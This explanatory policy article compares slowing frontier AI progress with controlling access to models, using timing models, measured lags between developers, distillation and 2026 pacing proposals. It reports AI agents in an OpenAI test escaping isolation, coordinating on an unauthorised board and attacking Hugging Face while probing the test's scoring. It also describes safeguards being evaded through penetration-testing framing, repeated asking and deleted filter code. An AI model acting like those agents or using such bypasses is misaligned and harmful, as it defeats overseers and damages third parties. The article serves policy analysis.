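# Governing capability growth versus governing access to AI models

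## From a new capability to a harmful use

The most capable AI models write software, find security flaws in it, and answer questions about chemistry and biology at the level of a trained specialist. Engineers and doctors want these abilities, and so do some criminals. Governments and AI developers have two broad ways to reduce the danger. They can slow the improvement of the best models, which limits what the best model can do next year, or they can control who can use, copy and run the models that exist today.

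The *frontier* is the set of the most capable AI models that exist at a given time, released or not. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing the rate at which frontier capabilities improve, without stopping development. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines *misuse* as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". This excludes accidents and cases where an AI system does harm against the wishes of both its developer and its user.

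People who agree that misuse is dangerous disagree about which limit to impose. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese scholars, Zheng Lefeng wants the two governments to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and criminals without constraining each other's AI development. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants legislation to pace the frontier. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards, and has little to do with how fast the company builds the next model. Part of his case for slowing down is that developers could lose control of their own systems, so pacing could be worthwhile even if it did nothing about misuse.

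Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes between policies with a "frontier target", which concern whichever models are best at the moment, and policies with a "fixed-capability target", which concern one particular ability, such as enough skill to help a novice break into the power grid. Misuse is mostly a fixed-capability problem, because an ability remains dangerous after better models appear and keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. Toner estimates that an ability that first requires a world-class computing cluster often needs only a good gaming chip a couple of years later. A rule that covers only the largest training runs will therefore apply to the first model with the ability but miss the small one that has it later.

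### The chain from training to harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. *Diffusion* is the spread of a capability from its first developer to other developers and users. Splitting diffusion into smaller stages helps in sorting controls, because a developer has much less control over a model once outsiders can download it than when only its employees can use it.

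Training comes first. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called *weights*, that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs are good. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, the main phase (pre-training) takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Compute* is the computing power used to train and run a model, and engineers measure the total in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. A later phase uses less compute to refine the model and train it to refuse certain requests, among other things.

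At this point, a developer can postpone the training run or remove dangerous material from the training data, and a government can restrict the supply of chips. In November 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The main purposes were to secure the company's weights and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend. So the company slowed its capability growth partly to tighten access. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches newsletter piece hostile to the company, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original start date or the new one.

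Employees then use the model before anyone else does. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80% of the company's code as of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Internal use matters for pacing because it can speed up progress through *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build more capable ones. Anthropic has promised a small limit on this: it will not use a new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026) quotes and then derides this promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The relevant controls on misuse at this stage are computer security and staff vetting, because the model has no customers yet and anyone who misuses it must be an insider or a thief.

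Next the developer may offer the model as a service. A *hosted model* runs on its provider's servers. Customers use it through a website or connect their own software to it through an application programming interface (API), without ever receiving the weights. The provider can therefore enforce *safeguards*, which are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, and monitoring of accounts. Anderljung and Hazell distinguish restrictions on what anyone may do with a model from restrictions on who may use it, for example through identity checks like those at a bank. *Trusted access* builds on identity checks by giving vetted users capabilities that the provider withholds from the public.

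A provider can also delay a model's release. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and has more recently kept some newer models from general release until its filters against misuse improve.

Users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into innocent-looking steps, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends several layers of safeguards rather than one. These safeguards also hinder legitimate work. A filter that blocks questions about virology will obstruct a would-be bioterrorist, but also, as Bernardi and colleagues observe, students and scientists who want to fight disease.

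The capability then spreads beyond the first developer by any of four routes. The developer or a rival may release an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone may download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases one-directional because a company can open a closed model at any time, but nobody can reverse the release. The developer can no longer see what people do with the model, and anyone with the skill can remove its safeguards. This sometimes takes very little skill. Anderljung and Hazell report that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

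Theft and leaks have the same effect without the developer's consent. Meta gave researchers its Llama model on request, and within a week someone had put it on the open internet. Abilities can also spread without the weights through *distillation*, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" and the student cheaply picks up some of the teacher's abilities. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, because it needs a better model to copy, but it speeds up diffusion even when the teacher is closed.

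The remaining route is independent development, in which a *follower* (a developer that reaches a given capability after the leaders do) trains its own model from scratch. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, argue that falling costs will let followers do this even if the leaders share nothing, and they call the interval before then a "critical period". The *lag* is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its appearance elsewhere. Most of the later argument depends on the length of the lag, which is an empirical question.

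Each route needs its own control: a decision not to publish weights, good security, limits on customers who collect a model's answers in bulk, and restrictions on chips. A government can impose all of these on its own companies and still have no control over a follower abroad that trains a model on its own hardware.

Somebody then has to use the capability to do harm. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a freely available program that uses AI models to automate much of a computer intrusion, from scouting the target to copying out its data. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and that attacks on South Korean financial institutions took personal information on about 67,000 people. ARTEX has no model of its own, so its operators plug in whichever they prefer,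 including frontier models. The FBI found that they mostly preferred the Flash models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which are capable and fairly cheap, and showed no visible guardrails when the attacker described the work as penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break into a system). Kyle Chan, in the Brookings collection, calls this kind of shopping around "safety arbitrage". Because attackers can switch models, a provider's strict safeguards limit misuse only of its own model.

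The software itself behaved much like an open-weight model. ARTEX's original developer took the code down on 8 October, and copies went on circulating.

Some of the best controls at the point of use have nothing to do with AI. A model may design a new toxin, but a poisoner still has to obtain the ingredients, many of which governments already restrict. The threat of prison also deters some people.

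The target's defences come last. Bernardi and colleagues use the example of a criminal who sends AI-written emails to trick a company's staff into giving up their passwords. The company can make the trick less likely to work by training its staff and limiting how many of them can open sensitive files. It can also plant false documents among the real ones beforehand, to limit the damage if the trick works. Such measures are *adaptation*, meaning changes in society that reduce the harm from a capability that is already available.

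*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a burst of critical software flaws that came to light in October 2026, and a *Wall Street Journal* report that emergency response teams were under strain. Lambert took the strain as a sign that the system was working, with more people and money going into repairs. That may be right, but the strain could also mean that the teams were struggling to keep up.

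### A simple model of the unprotected period

The order of events along the chain matters as much as the events themselves, and a small model makes the timing easier to discuss. The model is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. It uses three dates, in months from an arbitrary start:

- F is the month in which a dangerous capability first exists anywhere.
- W is the month in which the capability is widely available, so that a person with bad intentions and ordinary means can get it without any provider's supervision. It is the earliest of the dates at which open release, theft, distillation or independent development would make that possible.
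- D is the month in which adequate defences are in place.

The *unprotected period* is the time between wide availability and adequate defence:

Unprotected period = max(0, D − W)

The "max" sets the unprotected period to zero if defences are ready before the capability spreads. In the base case, F = 12, W = 18 and D = 30. The lag is six months, the defenders finish 18 months after the capability first appears, and the unprotected period is D − W = 30 − 18 = 12 months.

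Pacing is meant to delay F, access controls to delay W, and adaptation to make D earlier. F does not appear in the formula, so delaying it shortens the unprotected period only if this delays W by more than it delays D. The benefit of pacing therefore depends heavily on whether defenders use the extra time or wait until the danger is apparent.

W is the earliest of several dates, so delaying one of them moves W only as far as the next. Suppose open release would come in month 18, independent development in month 21, and theft and distillation later still. Even a perfectly effective ban on open release would then delay W by only three months. To delay it further, a government would also have to delay independent development.

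The closest precursor to this model is Toner's "adaptation buffer", a window in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. The buffer can start before F if forecasters see the capability coming. This matters a lot in the base case, because defenders who need 18 months and want to finish by month 18 must start in month 0, a year before the capability exists.

D is easy to set too early because it depends on when people install defences, not when they are published. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports that a working public exploit appeared the day after Gitea, a maker of software for storing code, issued a repair for a critical flaw. Attackers adapted the exploit to break into Gitea servers that lacked the repair and steal the code on them. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent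 writing and launching exploits*, describes an AI framework that, with no human input, exploited flaws for which repairs were available but not installed.

The model measures only how long society is unprotected, not how many people would attack during that time or how bad each attack would be. Two unprotected months for an engineered virus could do far more harm than two unprotected years for email fraud. Tse and colleagues treat the source of the threat and the resilience of society as separate factors from the AI model's capability for much this reason. They also note that the largest open-weight models take serious hardware and expertise to run and modify, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers. A single date for "widely available" hides the fact that W comes earlier for a state-backed group than for a lone amateur.

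The formula also wrongly treats the months between F and W as safe. People misuse hosted models even while the provider is monitoring them, and some do it through other people's accounts. Amazon's security researchers recorded ARTEX agents stealing credentials for AI services and then using them to pay for the search for more credentials, findings that The Vanguard USA also reports.

The three dates also affect one another. Defenders use frontier models to find flaws before attackers do, so delaying F can delay D. For some capabilities, D may never arrive. Heim and Pilz warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker, even against a defender with better models. F can also pass unnoticed. Toner suggests that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. F and W would then fall in the same month, leaving no time between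 them to prepare.

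## How capabilities spread beyond the leading developers

The time between F and W, when a dangerous capability exists but is not yet widely available, depends partly on how quickly training gets cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. These figures come from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), which sets out the model behind the Heim and Pilz article.

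### Access and performance

A developer in the model spends an amount i on training compute. Hardware prices determine how many operations the money buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines how much performance p comes out:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h stands for hardware and f_a for algorithms, and both improve over time. Performance is a direct measurement, such as how accurately a model predicts the next word in text it has not seen. A capability is what that performance makes possible in practice, such as writing working code. Performance rises fairly smoothly, but a capability can appear suddenly once performance passes a threshold.

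As training gets cheaper each year, more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance (the *access effect*). Every developer, including the richest, also gets more performance from a given budget (the *performance effect*).

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with three actors: a very large investor in compute, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with "Capability X". The large investor can do so after the first round of efficiency gains, the company after the second, and the individual after the third. By then the large investor is well beyond X. Heim and Pilz add a second, more dangerous capability, Y, which the large investor already has when the company reaches X.

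A leading developer can stay ahead while a dangerous capability reaches everyone. The capability remains as dangerous as it was, and the leader's better model protects potential victims only if somebody uses it for defence. That defence could still fail. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone designed with a weaker one.

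The model assumes that every actor's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. But the leaders' spending has grown much faster than anyone else's. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 three years later. Leading developers have also stopped publishing many of their algorithms, so followers get some efficiency gains late or have to rediscover them. Both facts widen the lead. The third assumption overstates the lead, because a follower that can download a model does not have to train one.

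Leading developers can also lose their lead if a task has a performance ceiling. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and more spending has barely improved it since. Some kinds of misuse may have low ceilings too, since a scam email only has to fool its reader. Not every dangerous capability starts out expensive. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. Many developers could afford to train a similarly specialised tool for designing pathogens from the start.

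### How long a capability stays expensive

Suppose that a capability costs C dollars to train today, that the cost falls k-fold each year, and that some actor can spend B dollars. After t years the cost is C/k^t. Setting this equal to B and solving for t gives the wait until the actor can afford it:

t = ln(C/B) / ln k

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a capability that costs $1 billion and an actor with $10 million, C/B is 100 and ln 100 is about 4.6. The wait is then:

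| Yearly fall in cost (k) | Years from $1 billion to $10 million |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 |
| 16-fold | 1.7 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 |

The historical figures in the paper by Pilz, Heim and Brown point to the slow end of the table. In the ImageNet example, the cost fell 200-fold in four years, or about 3.8-fold a year. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 price, which is about 3.2-fold a year. AI chips doubled in operations per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these two trends imply a fall of about 3.6-fold a year. However, the figures stop in 2022 and rely heavily on image recognition.

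Estimates that count more than cheaper training give much higher rates. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute gives a lead of about 13 months, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. If a developer with a sixteenth of the compute is only 13 months behind, its shortfall must be shrinking by about 13-fold a year. Most of that probably comes from growing budgets. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of compute in the largest training runs every six months, or fourfold growth a year. Including better algorithms, at their rate for image recognition, brings the total to about tenfold.

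The choice of task also matters. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that having small models learn from a larger one reduced the compute needed several-fold on a test of graduate-level science questions, but by several orders of magnitude on a mathematics test. A 60-fold yearly fall is therefore conceivable for a narrow skill that followers can copy, but much less plausible for general ability. Some inventions also save more compute at large scale than at small, so a rate measured on the biggest models may overstate the savings for a developer with $10 million to spend.

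For a given k, the delay depends only on the ratio of C to B, so every tenfold drop in budget adds the same delay, which is 2.1 years at k = 3 and under seven months at k = 60. If everyone had to train their own model, a state agency would get the capability years before a small criminal group did. But most people who misuse AI will never train a model. They can wait for one well-funded follower to publish its weights, and after that they need only the hardware to run the model or a company that will run it for them. Researchers try to measure the time until that publication.

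### Measured lags

Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures general ability with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. It has compared open-weight models with closed ones, and Chinese models with American ones. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skills, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the results for two leading open-weight models. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one of the same models in five domains (CAISI, 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a more recent cyber comparison.

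| Measured by | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight against best closed models, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | The same, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese against best American models, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
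| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five domains | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of the lag vary partly because of the rule used to decide when one model has caught up with another. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as level if it won in at least 5% of these recalculations. Under this generous test, the average lag is four months. If the open-weight model's central score has to be strictly higher, the average lag rises to six months, which is close to the seven-month figure for Chinese models.

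The open-weight group includes American models, the Chinese group includes closed ones, and the Chinese average covers a period in which the gap once reached 14 months. The difference between the two figures therefore does not measure the effect of openness or of nationality.

AISI measured a longer lag behind the leading developers on a long simulated attack than on short tasks. It gave the models 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI then ran the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven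 months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro finished below Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new, so its lag was longer than AISI's headline range of four to seven months.

AISI gives the long simulations less weight because it has few of them. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so these results do not translate directly into success against a real company. But a serious intrusion requires many steps in sequence, so the longer lag is probably more relevant to somebody planning one.

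In AISI's unpublished tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025, the cyber lag was six to ten months, so it appears to have shrunk. This may not last, because in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded, and neither GLM-5.2 nor DeepSeek V4-Pro had matched them. Epoch AI's October figure of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 could reflect those jumps, though it also comes from different tests.

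Public benchmarks may understate how far other developers trail the leading ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The analysis also notes that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often rent open-weight models from outside hosting companies, some of which serve a degraded version.

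Release dates are another problem because they don't show how long a developer kept a model to itself. A lag measured from the general release of Anthropic's Mythos, for example, leaves out the four months the company held it back. Chinese developers tend to release quickly, so the ChinaTalk article adds two months to the American lead, based on its author's personal estimate, which would make the lead about nine months. The months before release help defenders only if they have access to the model or at least know what it can do.

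All these figures measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. Defenders need the second number, which depends on assumptions about future compute and talent. Developers also release models at intervals, so the lag grows every day until the follower's next release and then drops. An average lag of four months is therefore compatible with a dangerous capability becoming downloadable after two months or after seven.

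Once a capability has spread, it soon becomes cheap to use. A full run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. DeepSeek had trained refusals into V4-Pro, but AISI got past them by asking again. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year. That lag determines how soon someone can use a capability at home without a company monitoring them.

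### What followers gain from distillation

Falling costs alone cannot explain lags this short. At k = 3, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute and a constant budget would be about two and a half years behind. If both budgets grow at the historical pace, the lag falls to 13 months by the Institute for Progress estimate. The measured lag for Chinese developers is about seven months, so followers must be getting something from the leaders. Distillation is the most discussed explanation.

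In the original form of distillation, the student model learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities for every possible next word. A customer of a hosted model normally sees only the finished text, so a trailing developer sends the model many prompts and trains its own model on the answers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that the developer can target particular skills by choosing the prompts. Distillation saves resources because the student imitates worked solutions instead of having to discover them through trial and error.

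Much distillation is legitimate. Developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and some, including OpenAI, sell tools that let customers do the same. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reserves "adversarial" for cases that often involve covert access and a breach of the teacher model's terms of use. The Forum notes that the result depends partly on how many of the teacher's answers a follower can collect and how much compute it has to train on them. It also warns that a follower can copy the teacher's abilities without its safety measures.

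Coding ability is especially suited to being copied by training on another model's outputs. When a model works as a coding agent, it edits files and runs tests on the customer's own machine, so the customer sees each action even if the provider hides the model's reasoning. A developer trying to catch up can automatically check whether the code works and train on the examples that do. According to ChinaTalk, coding is also where Chinese developers seem to have copied most and where they are closest to American developers. This raises a concern about misuse, because writing an exploit is a form of coding.

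Distillation requires little data by the standards of AI training. DeepSeek's engineers distilled their reasoning model, R1, into several smaller models using about 800,000 examples, or around 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). According to Epoch AI, R1 scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science questions, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. The smallest model did better on an easier mathematics test, scoring 83.9% against R1's 97.3%. A small distilled model can therefore perform well on the skill its developer targeted while losing much of the original model's ability in other areas.

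Epoch AI cautions that the evidence is thin but concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold across a broad range of abilities, though probably not tenfold. ChinaTalk reports an Institute for Progress estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months of lead that the American compute advantage would otherwise give, leaving a lead close to the one Epoch AI measures. If a 16-fold compute advantage is worth 13 months, and each further month requires the same multiple of compute, then half of that lead corresponds to a fourfold advantage, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of the savings. But both estimates rely on the R1 experiments, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had used different data.

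The ChinaTalk article's estimates are also hard to reconcile. If the true lead is nine months once unreleased models are counted, and compute alone would give a lead of 13 months, then distillation and everything else that followers copy shorten the lead by only about four months in total. The article estimates that this total is more than 6.5 months. That could still be right if American developers have advantages besides compute, such as better researchers, but the discrepancy shows how uncertain these numbers are.

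OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published accounts of distillation in 2026, which Toner (2026) cites in testimony to the US Senate. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. It counted about 16 million exchanges, of which MiniMax accounted for some 13 million, mostly on agentic coding. If an exchange averages 10,000 tokens, 10 million exchanges would contain 100 billion tokens, about 25 times what the R1 experiments used. ChinaTalk describes a campaign that came to light in September, in which Alibaba made 151 million exchanges aimed at software engineering and long tasks, and reports that Xiaomi harvested customers' coding sessions. The increase may reflect better detection as well as more copying, and the number of exchanges does not show how much they improved the models trained on them.

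Several writers think the leading developers exaggerate the role of distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) accepts that a frontier model's outputs give a student model a very efficient start in learning to reason, but denies that they are the main cause of Chinese progress. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) asks policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict models because of it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, since it sells the model it accuses others of copying.

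A distilled model can sometimes outperform the original. A White House memorandum of April 2026 claimed that covertly distilled models do not reproduce the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this no longer consistently holds, and points to the cyber abilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. The two positions can be reconciled, because distillation alone may leave a model short of the original, but a follower can then use reinforcement learning, in which the model improves through trial and error, to overtake the original on a skill the follower prioritizes. Epoch AI notes that followers still need to do this training themselves.

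### The other advantages of coming second

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from the cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another, because distillation is only one of the ways a follower benefits. Followers would still get the other benefits if every provider stopped distillation, and those benefits affect what followers would do if the leaders slowed down.

The most basic way capabilities spread is through the knowledge that something works. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, and several other developers had their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 used about a tenth of o1's training compute, although the o1 figure is a guess. Earlier, in biology, a small academic team built RoseTTAFold within seven months of AlphaFold 2, with only an outline of how DeepMind had done it. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of structural accuracy, compared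 with about 90% for AlphaFold 2.

Ideas also spread through published papers, gossip and researchers who change jobs. Epoch AI doubts that this closes much of the gap between leaders and followers, because the leaders can also read the followers' papers and hire their staff. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they still have to do their own research despite copying.

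Leading developers pay a premium for new datasets and for training environments, which are simulated tasks where a model can practise and receive a score. The sellers often offer the same products more widely some months later, at a much lower price. Developers that are behind can then get similar training for less and spend the savings on compute. This involves no deception and breaks no terms of use.

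Followers gain the most capability by stealing a model's weights. Distillation requires a training run and yields only a partial copy, while stolen weights retain all the model's abilities and are ready to run on suitable hardware. Pilz and colleagues expect competitors, states and major terrorist groups to attempt such thefts. If one succeeded, the average lag between leading developers and followers would no longer apply to that model. If the thief also kept the theft secret, neither the developer nor the people preparing defences would know that their time to prepare had ended.

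## Slowing the growth of frontier capabilities

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and 1,224 a day later, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would require, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argue that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. They add that competition discourages any company or country from slowing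 down alone.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing from the signatories. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the wording was far too mild for a technology that some experts think has a 90% chance of destroying civilisation.

### What the proposals would require

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown in three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to check whether it keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government support because some agreements between rivals are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate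 with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access and has since begun working with them.

Amodei's November essay turns the plan into an outline for a law, and the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI sets out its terms. The law would cover only frontier companies. They would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as when they release it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. Two further measures act directly on speed:

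- **Waiting period.** For 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later frontier models, although it could use it for safety work. An agency could lengthen the wait.
- **Capability thresholds.** An agency such as CAISI would stop companies from training or deploying models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

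Amodei prefers such thresholds to a cap on computing power, but does not propose values for them. A threshold lets a company with good safeguards continue, whereas a cap holds back every developer, however careful. It would be difficult for the agency to decide what counts as a matching improvement.

Hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It also relies on capability thresholds, and a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. OpenAI also wants a limit, which could change over time, on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, even if researchers make it perfectly aligned. Diario TI notes that the proposal would have companies agree on the standards and gives government no specific role.

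*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, offers more detailed options. It suggests that a government could order a temporary halt by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. A milder rule would reserve at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. Companies would have to publish the safety research, so a company that disguised capabilities work as safety research would be giving it to competitors. Another option would let companies use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The group would prefer to limit the risk each company creates, as estimated by several independent assessors, if such a system could be run well.

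These rules could have odd effects on misuse. A quota for customers would probably make existing models cheaper and more plentiful, for criminals as well as everyone else. The nine-month rule would probably give the public new models before developers could use them for research. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage, because society would see new capabilities earlier. But the safeguards on the public version would have to be good from the start.

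### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. He presents it as an experiment that the company may extend. Anthropic also delayed pre-training from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei said that no safety incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

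The company says it used the time to move dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with more than 100 to follow, and to fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It also built tightly restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal. Better protection against theft reduces misuse even if the next model arrives on time, so some of the benefit comes from how the company used the delay.

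A six-week delay is small compared with the recent acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a company that made no progress for six weeks of the year would still improve its models about 1.8 times as fast as before. Anthropic's researchers can also keep improving their methods during the delay and then train a better model in January. Amodei calls the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

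### Recursive self-improvement and misaligned agents

The main reason for the proposed slowdown is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. In the September essay, Amodei says that progress accelerated drastically around the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was increasingly able to help build the next generation. METR's researchers also believed that AI assistance explained much of the faster progress at Anthropic. If each model shortens the work on its successor, there is also less time to test and correct each one.

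The other reason is an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using computers on their own. The agents broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

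Nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets, and the damage was small. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults might be able to take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a guess about a trend, but it shows why he wants safety research to catch up before capabilities grow further.

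Limits on public access, such as identity checks on customers, filters on their requests and a refusal to publish weights, would not have prevented the incident, because the harm arose inside OpenAI's own testing. A sealed test environment and better monitoring might have stopped it. Jasmine Sun, speaking on a ChinaTalk podcast, thinks the incident alarmed people because no terrorist was involved and the developer had failed to control its own agents. Nathan Lambert was less surprised, since OpenAI had run many copies of a persistent model without its usual safeguards and given them a hard hacking task.

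Misuse is a smaller part of the case for pacing. Amodei lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks of AI, but neither is one of the two developments he says changed his mind. The AI Futures Project mentions misuse in a footnote. Some signatories of the open letter give it more weight. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, for example, worries that new models every couple of weeks will raise the consequences of both misuse and misalignment faster than anyone can reduce them.

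### The effect on the unprotected period

A slowdown could still reduce misuse, even if that is not its main purpose. In the base case of the timing model, a dangerous capability first exists in month 12 (F), becomes widely available in month 18 (W) and meets adequate defences in month 30 (D). Suppose that a law halves the leaders' pace from month 0, so that they reach the capability in month 24. The result depends on what followers and defenders do:

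| Case | F | W | D | Unprotected period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 12 | 18 | 30 | 12 months |
| Followers stay six months behind the leaders | 24 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
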